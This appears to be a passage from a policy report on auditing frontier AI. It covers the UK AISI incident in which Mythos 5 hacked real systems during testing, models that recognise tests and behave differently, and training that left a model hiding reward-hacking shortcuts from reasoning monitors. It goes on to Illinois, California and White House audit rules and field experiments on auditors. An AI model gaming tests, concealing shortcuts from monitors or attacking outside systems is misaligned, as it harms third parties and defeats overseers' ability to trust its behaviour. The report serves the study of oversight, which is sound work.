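Anthropic's first public response gave little detail. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was investigating and that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about safe testing. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day that the institute published its findings. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. The two teams had shared their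 findings, and a few researchers on each side could read unredacted transcripts. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review, which is sensible because the institute was investigating its own accident.

Anthropic had meanwhile been examining similar incidents from its own tests. In July it described three of them as closer to operational failures, because the model's written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It later withdrew this reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed from what the model said. Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident, which it found while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR's outside investigation had begun.

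Anthropic also made changes. It now tests models before release on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, blocks some dangerous actions as they happen, and sets requirements for partners who test unreleased models without safeguards. In its simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

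These are real repairs, but it isn't clear that the British finding would count as answered under the Belfer study's rules. An investigation is not a mitigation, and Anthropic presented most of these changes as lessons from its own four incidents. The case shows that a developer can respond seriously to bad news, and that it is hard to tell which finding prompted a change when several similar ones arrive within weeks. The failure was also unusually public and involved strangers on the internet, which put much more pressure on the company than a worrying score in a laboratory test would have.

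The institute has continued to publish unfavorable findings since. In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. The institute tested the model before its public release, this time entirely in simulation and with OpenAI's filters off. Those filters are meant to block this kind of activity, so the finding didn't show that the released product was equally dangerous.

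### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise a test from details such as an implausible company name or a task that seems designed to tempt it, and then behave differently. This differs from a factory inspection, which staff can prepare for but the machines cannot detect.

Suppose a model attacks in 30% of the cases it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises one test in ten, the evaluator will measure an attack rate of 27%. If the next version recognises eight in ten, the measured rate will fall to 6%, even though it would behave the same as before outside the laboratory.

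Models' ability to recognise tests may already affect results. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models, but thought part of the improvement might come from its greater awareness that someone could be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions.

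Recognising a simulation can also raise the measured rate of harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that developers cannot always excuse such behaviour as harmless, like shooting people in a video game, because Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning about real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has recognised the simulation.

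Krywko describes a related experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, changed only the identity of the person giving the model a task. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to be an AI lab employee. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that such recognition was no longer visible in newer models.

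Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. This would help, because evaluators want to know how the model behaves in ordinary use. Steinhardt has objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen, and a sample large enough to catch a rare attack would probably come too late for the first victims. Evaluators need both tests and samples, though neither is fully reliable.

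### When training changes the record

Many evaluators rely on a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached an answer, but training can damage that record. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well. Taking a shortcut means earning a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

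Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the finished work also became 26% more common, so the model was not behaving more honestly.

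If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have reported fewer of them, while the number it missed had roughly quadrupled.

This was one small training run, and no production model came out of it. Google compared it with a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. The penalty therefore probably caused the difference. Google gave the episode as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

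The mechanism is close to colonisation, as when hospital clerks who fear blame enter "patient unavailable" more often. But training can have this effect without any fear of blame, because it makes whatever behaviour the penalty does not cover more common. An audit trail can therefore become misleading even if nobody decided to deceive the auditor.

Misleading reasoning can also arise without such a penalty. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Checking a model's actions as well as its explanations gives evaluators some protection against this. The institute's security team, for example, noticed the traffic through Tor.

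### The five signs in outside testing

Outside evaluations are strongest in what they check. They test the hazard itself, and the UK institute's experiments compared what models said with what they did. The test conditions, however, are a compromise. After July the institute had good reason to keep its agents away from real people, but a model can recognise a simulation more easily than a real setting.

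Evaluators usually design their own tests, so developers have less control over the criteria than the platforms do in Europe. But there is no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government proposal, would have evaluators publish enough for others to judge the quality of a test and, where feasible, repeat it.

The record on evaluators' independence is mixed. Nearly all of them need the developer's permission to do their best work, and some accept its money. But they have published 211 adverse findings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they exist only to reassure.

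The consequences of the tests provide the strongest support for Power's thesis. Developers documented a specific response to 14% of the significant findings, and the researchers found one binding action by a government. Developers may have fixed some of the other problems without documenting it, so the evidence doesn't establish decoupling, but outsiders can't rule it out either.

How people use the results depends on who writes them up. Readers of a detailed report from UK AISI or METR can learn which tests a model failed and how far to trust those tests. If the developer instead publishes its own summary, or uses an exit clause and announces only that a review took place, the evaluator's name may be the most persuasive part of what it publishes.

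## The American audit requirements of 2026

Evaluators have so far tested frontier models mostly because developers let them. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires the largest developers to pay for an outside audit every year, starting in 2028. California set up a system for approving AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Six companies also promised President Trump that they would each bring in an outside auditor, and they have until the end of December 2026 to hire one. Few or no audits under these measures exist yet, so any judgement about how the measures will work is a prediction based on the rules.

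### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the yearly audit as the law's main addition. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house.

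Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on January 1, 2028. A company that grows into the category later has 90 days to comply.

The law covers the risk of a catastrophe in which a frontier model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things the law lists, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law would not cover the hospital's referral system, even if it harmed 60 patients in separate incidents.

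### The developer's own framework as the criterion

From 2028 each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of this part of the act, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

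The criteria come mostly from the developer. A framework has to explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the act doesn't name any standards or set any thresholds. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which cover how to conduct an audit rather than how safe a model has to be.

Suppose two developers test how often their models can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The first has promised in its framework to add safeguards before release if the success rate passes 10%, but it measures 12% and releases the model without them. The second has set its threshold at 30% and measures 25%. The first developer has broken the law and its auditor should report the violation, while the second gets a clean audit even though its model succeeds about twice as often.

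The first developer could also have raised its threshold to 15% before the release. The act allows this if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The main restraint is embarrassment, since anyone can compare the published frameworks and ask why one company's threshold is three times another's.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior people have the responsibility and authority to run them. This assessment is very close to Power's idea of the "control of control". None of these requirements obliges the auditor to test a model.

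### Access, publication and penalties

A determined auditor could still go further than the list. She must be able to draw on technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and she gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. She could argue that she needs to rerun the test to tell whether a developer respected its 10% threshold. But the act doesn't mention access to models or interviews with staff, so a developer could argue that a model isn't a "material". The developer may also make her read documents on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes, which would make it hard to check long records of a model's behaviour.

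Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The report has to name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so the personal ties that critics held against METR should at least appear in the report. The act has no equivalent of the EU's ten-year limit on auditing the same platform. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a bad report, as X did.

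The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver it. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The trade secrets ground probably deserves the most attention, because it could cover most of what a developer knows about its own models. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as the same concerns allow.

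Oddly, the redacted version also goes to the state, including the attorney general, who alone can sue under the act. A separate provision exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some.

A developer that doesn't get an audit, or that breaks its own framework, risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't penalize a bad audit as such, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But the attorney general could still use the report to bring a case, because a documented deviation from the framework may itself be a violation.

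In New York City, outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer without a posted audit needed one. Illinois will probably avoid this problem. Its law covers only a handful of companies, and starting in 2027 they must file disclosure statements with the state's emergency management agency, which publishes a list of those that have filed.

The act gives the state other sources of information. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an employee responsible for managing such risks tells the state about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act, the developer may not retaliate. An employee may well know that a control doesn't work even if an auditor has seen only the document describing it.

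### What California's SB 813 ended up requiring

Accounts of California's SB 813 differ, mostly because legislators rewrote it many times before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a summary last checked six days after the signing, still describes a new state commission to oversee AI, which the final law does not include.

The early versions were much more ambitious. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private body had certified the model. The attorney general would have designated these bodies, which would have had to address particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and withdraw the certificate from any model that fell short. A later draft replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption that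 the developer had taken reasonable care. In another version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written "advanced safety standards" for systems, set substantially above the legal minimum.

The legislators were probably wise to drop the immunity, because a developer that cared only about avoiding blame would have paid well for a certificate that blocked lawsuits, whether or not it made anyone safer. But they also dropped the duty to certify models against real dangers.

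The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government, to decide by January 1, 2028 how AI auditors can apply to become "independent verification organisations", which criteria they have to meet, and when the agency can suspend them. Applicants submit their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, among other things, each applicant's technical expertise, its independence from the companies it assesses, and its handling of conflicts of interest.

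A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It can lose its designation for conflicts of interest, poor documentation, misleading audit reports or lapses in its own cybersecurity. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, but the law doesn't require it to report what it found.

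The law expressly does not require a developer to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

Newsom signed the companion law, AB 1405, which deals with registration, on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California's registry of AI auditors is due by January 1, 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits can begin, so developers looking for auditors for those first audits can't count on it.

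### A definition that changed in August

SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. Until the final weeks before it passed, the bill defined the term as an audit of whether the AI system itself met "minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements". Legislators amended the bill three times in August and passed it on August 30 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

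The change in definition is a very clear example of the shift Power described. Under the old definition, an auditor of the referral system would have had to determine whether it ranked patients reliably enough, but she can now check instead whether the developer has a process for determining this.

A practical argument for the change is that California has few legal minimums for the safety of an AI model, so an auditor using the old definition would often have had no standard to measure against. The state's existing law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a framework, and an auditor can check whether they have processes for following it.

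The new definition may also matter less than it seems, because the law's criteria for verification organisations concern a different kind of work. The agency is supposed to choose organisations for their skill in assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model", and it must consider how they do this for systems in operation. An organisation doesn't have to audit legal compliance to qualify. The same organisation could therefore test models for dangerous abilities in one contract and read compliance manuals in the next, both as a state-designated organisation, and a customer would have to read the report to know which kind of work it had done.

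Virginia's HB 797, also from 2026, takes up the independent verification of AI as well.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the substance of the four commitments:

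1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
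4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first commitment addresses the danger itself, which the companies knew from experience was real. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording on hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed. The other three commitments are about checking the controls and then reviewing those checks. "As intended" is a weak criterion when the company decides what is intended. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would meet it by stopping half.

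The second commitment may also address the wrong weakness. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If so, people inside the company had already noticed a problem, and another internal team would help only if the executives listened to it.

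Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

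So a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards she will audit against. That could be useful if she criticises the standards while they are still drafts, but she could also help write them and then judge her own work.

The accord doesn't settle who is qualified to do the audit, what counts as independence or how to handle a conflict of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. The December commitments also set no deadline for finishing the audit, according to Stan, and none requires a company to publish it. A company could keep the promise either by hiring an accounting firm to read its policies or by hiring an organisation like METR to attack its models.

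Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells this kind of assessment, as she discloses in her article. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for auditors, accreditation where appropriate and independent review of their work. These are sensible, but they would suit an established assessment firm better than a small non-profit that is good at finding dangerous behaviour. Despite her commercial interest, anyone can confirm the gap she describes by reading the accord, which lacks the definitions. She also concedes that firms like hers need help from technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them.

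She describes one promising product, from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a traditional report on a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of the agents, so it should keep up with new models, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### The three measures compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
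| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and pays the auditor? | The developer, which has to have an audit every year | Whoever wants an assessment; the state approves some auditors | The company |
| What are the criteria? | The act's duties, including the developer's own framework | State law for a covered audit; otherwise largely the auditor's methods | Whether controls operate "as intended" |
| What access does the auditor get? | All materials reasonably necessary, possibly only on site | Whatever the two sides agree | Whatever the two sides agree |
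| Who reads the report? | The public and the state, after redactions | Whoever the two sides agree; the state sees only a yearly report on methods | The board committee |
| What follows a bad result? | A possible fine, if it reveals a violation | Nothing automatic; a court may take the audit into account | The company promises to fix the problem |

Of the three, only the accord commits the company to fixing whatever the auditor finds. On paper, this addresses the worst weakness of the existing outside tests, since developers have documented a specific response to only 14% of the significant findings. But if nobody outside the company sees the findings or the repairs, outsiders won't be able to calculate a similar figure for the accord.

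### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the Illinois law think self-reporting is no longer enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with earlier ones in California and New York, which generally rely on documents that developers write about themselves. Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on a draft of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared AI audits with audited financial statements and said that businesses couldn't work without such statements.

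When AI auditors judge a model's dangers, they have no equivalent of the agreed rules that accountants use to judge a company's profits, so the comparison with financial auditing is less helpful than it sounds.

The California Chamber of Commerce made roughly this argument against the draft. It called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and a way to judge auditors' quality, and warned that a registry would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The Chamber is right that standards are lacking, and New York's bias audits show what can go wrong without them. But standards rarely come before practice, and the EU's platform audits at least gave critics some benchmarks to argue about. SB 813 partly meets the objection by giving the state until 2028 to develop criteria for auditors, although it doesn't ask for criteria on how safe a model should be.

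Another complaint is that each state adds its own rules. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. But the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

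This helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both backed California's laws. A company that sells the same model in every state would rather prepare for one kind of audit than for several, and SB 813 tells the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to avoid duplicate work where it can. The law also doesn't require the two companies to hire an auditor. If they do hire one and are later sued, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Both companies already work with outside evaluators, so a state designation would make reviews they already planned more credible and make rivals without such reviews look worse. These advantages don't make the companies' support insincere, but they do make it weak evidence that the laws will be demanding.

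Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text is consistent with both descriptions, since it says that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

### What Congress could change

Bills in Congress differ widely on outside checks. The VET AI Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2024, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assessments of AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme and bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they take part. This second bill would stop developers from choosing their own tester, which Illinois, California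 and the accord all allow.

In case a federal law passes, Illinois lets its emergency management agency designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead of state rules, but only if they include incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The accord would be unlikely to qualify, because it doesn't require incident reports and doesn't define its audit.

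### Predictions from the five signs

The audits in Illinois will probably resemble the EU's platform audits, because the rules are similar. The EU auditors were toughest on duties where they could simply look up whether a platform had complied. An Illinois auditor can easily establish that a developer published its framework late, but she will find it much harder to write that its safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate, and she only has to determine under the law whether the developer has substantially complied. Most reports are therefore likely to be favourable overall, with deviations on minor points and a long chapter on internal controls.

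An audit report would count heavily against this prediction, and against Power's thesis, if it found that a developer had released a model that crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, and the developer then withdrew the model or paid a penalty. The Illinois law makes this possible because the framework is binding and the report is public. This outcome is most likely at a company with a strict framework, which is unfortunate because the developer that had promised the most would be the one fined.

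California's system will depend on demand for assessments from designated organisations. If insurers, large customers or courts start to ask for them, developers will have a reason to commission them, and the agency's criteria will matter a great deal. Without such demand, the designation could become a credential that auditors hold but rarely use. The law tries to limit this by requiring the agency to state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. People easily overlook such notices, which has benefited holders of CE marks and ISO certificates.

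Judged by its design, the accord shows the most signs of drift. Its auditor checks controls against the company's own intentions, works for the company and reports to its board. The company can announce that it has had an independent audit without publishing any of it. The accord could still work better than this in practice, because it allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor and does not stop a company from hiring a demanding one and publishing everything. The first evidence should arrive in January 2027 and show whom the six companies hired and whether any contract gives the auditor a right to publish.

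## Field experiments with auditors and inspectors

In Illinois and under the White House accord, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors. Economists have tested how much this arrangement matters in Indian factories. Power's critics complained that he picked cases to fit his thesis. The economists couldn't pick out failures in this way, because they assigned the types of audit at random.

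### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. Until the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

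In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write that regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

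The board barely read the reports because it didn't trust them. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers asked a court to end the audits because the board did nothing with them. In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the board not to let the data "collect dust".

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the board on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

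- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
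- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there did not know that their reports could be checked, so the comparison shows how they normally reported.

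### Readings just under the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particles in boiler smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the true readings from the back-checks did not. This rules out the possibility that plants were cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, or that the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Under the old system, 59% of the back-checks were over the limit, but only 7% of the auditors' readings were. The auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

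Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while back-checks found that 56% were. About 29 readings in every 100 were therefore false passes. The new system cut this by about 80%, to 5 or 6 in every 100.

### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

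The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the ones furthest over it. The board's penalties probably explain why those plants responded most. When its inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A plant slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face these penalties, even if its auditor reported honestly.

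The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate by almost half. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations. They estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

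In 2015 the board adopted random assignment across the state, using software that prevents auditors and officials from influencing who audits which plant. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment can't show which of the four parts made auditors more honest, because plants under the new system got all of them together, except the bonus, which came later. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

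The researchers argued that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks an auditor's work, she can accept higher pay and still invent the readings. If she faces back-checks but still needs plants to hire her, she gains from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment removes that motive, but she may still skip the measurements if her fee doesn't cover them. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

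Auditors at plants under the new system reported falling pollution throughout the first year, then a jump when pay for accuracy began in the second. The researchers didn't randomise this change, so something else that happened at the same time could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after one of their clients there had a back-check.

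In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new system, which suggests that the reform changed how firms reported and didn't only attract honest ones.

### More inspections without less pollution

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat, this time with the board's own inspectors. They randomly chose 481 of 960 plants for extra inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports that these plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But the board did not find a greater number of extreme polluters among them, and their average pollution did not fall significantly.

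An official who counted inspections and citations would have called the programme a success, which is the kind of result Power would expect. The published version of the study, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), suggests why the programme did not work better. Inspectors normally concentrated on the plants they suspected, and the researchers' model implies that these inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random assignment worked well for matching auditors with plants, because it stopped plants from choosing a lenient one, but it worked poorly for deciding which plants to inspect.

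### Safety inspections in California

Random inspections had better results in California, where the state's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection by lottery from 1996 to 2006. Its inspectors are public officials who look at the workplace itself. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones.

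Levine (2012) summarised the results in testimony to Congress. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims was 26% lower. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted insurance claims instead of relying on the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can make injuries seem to rise after a visit. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, but their estimate for sales was consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

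The agency chose firms by lottery, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from and had to find similar firms for comparison. The study is therefore not a true randomised experiment, so the US Department of Labor's review rated its causal evidence as "moderate".

In a later study, a federal programme randomly chose which of some of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and researchers followed 13,251 of them. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the funder called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

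Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a larger effect from the same programme, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9% over five years. The two estimates probably differ partly because they treat workplaces that lost the lottery differently, and 24% of those workplaces were inspected within the next three years anyway. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better, which fits the Gujarat result.

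### Who pays the supply-chain auditor

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, but these audits can fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Only weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

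In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
| --- | --- |
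| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| An auditor had visited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more violation |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Graduate degrees and unannounced visits made no clear difference.

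The evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat in two ways. Nobody assigned the auditors or the payment at random, although the company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. More importantly, nobody went back to count the true violations. An auditor who lists more problems has probably looked harder, but she may be fussier about trivial ones. Recorded violations also fell with each successive audit of a factory, which could mean that factories fixed their problems or learned to hide them.

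Who paid the auditor had a surprisingly small effect compared with the change in Gujarat. This may be because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid still had less power over the auditor than a plant in Gujarat did.

### Certified safety management

A company can also get a certificate for its safety management system. OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard for such systems until ISO 45001 replaced it. It required procedures, as the ISO standard for AI management does, but set no maximum number of injuries. This makes it a good test of Power's "control of control", because researchers can see whether checking the procedures reduces injuries.

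The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to seek a certificate. To show Congress how badly this can mislead, Levine used the example of an American government scheme that admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 firms with average rates adopt the scheme's methods, and the methods do nothing. After two years, some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will appear to have improved because of the methods.

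*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that American workplaces with OHSAS 18001 certificates were safer than comparable ones, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. The study then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, compared their changes over time, and estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that safety improved after certification at 211 American manufacturers.

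*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found a much weaker link between certification and safety in Spain. It compared 1,898 certified firms with 3,249 others. The certified firms had somewhat fewer minor and serious accidents per employee, but these differences could be due to chance. They had far more fatal accidents, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05. Spanish firms in dangerous industries were more likely to get certified, so the higher rate doesn't show that certification causes deaths. This selection made certified workplaces look worse, whereas selection in the American data made them look better.

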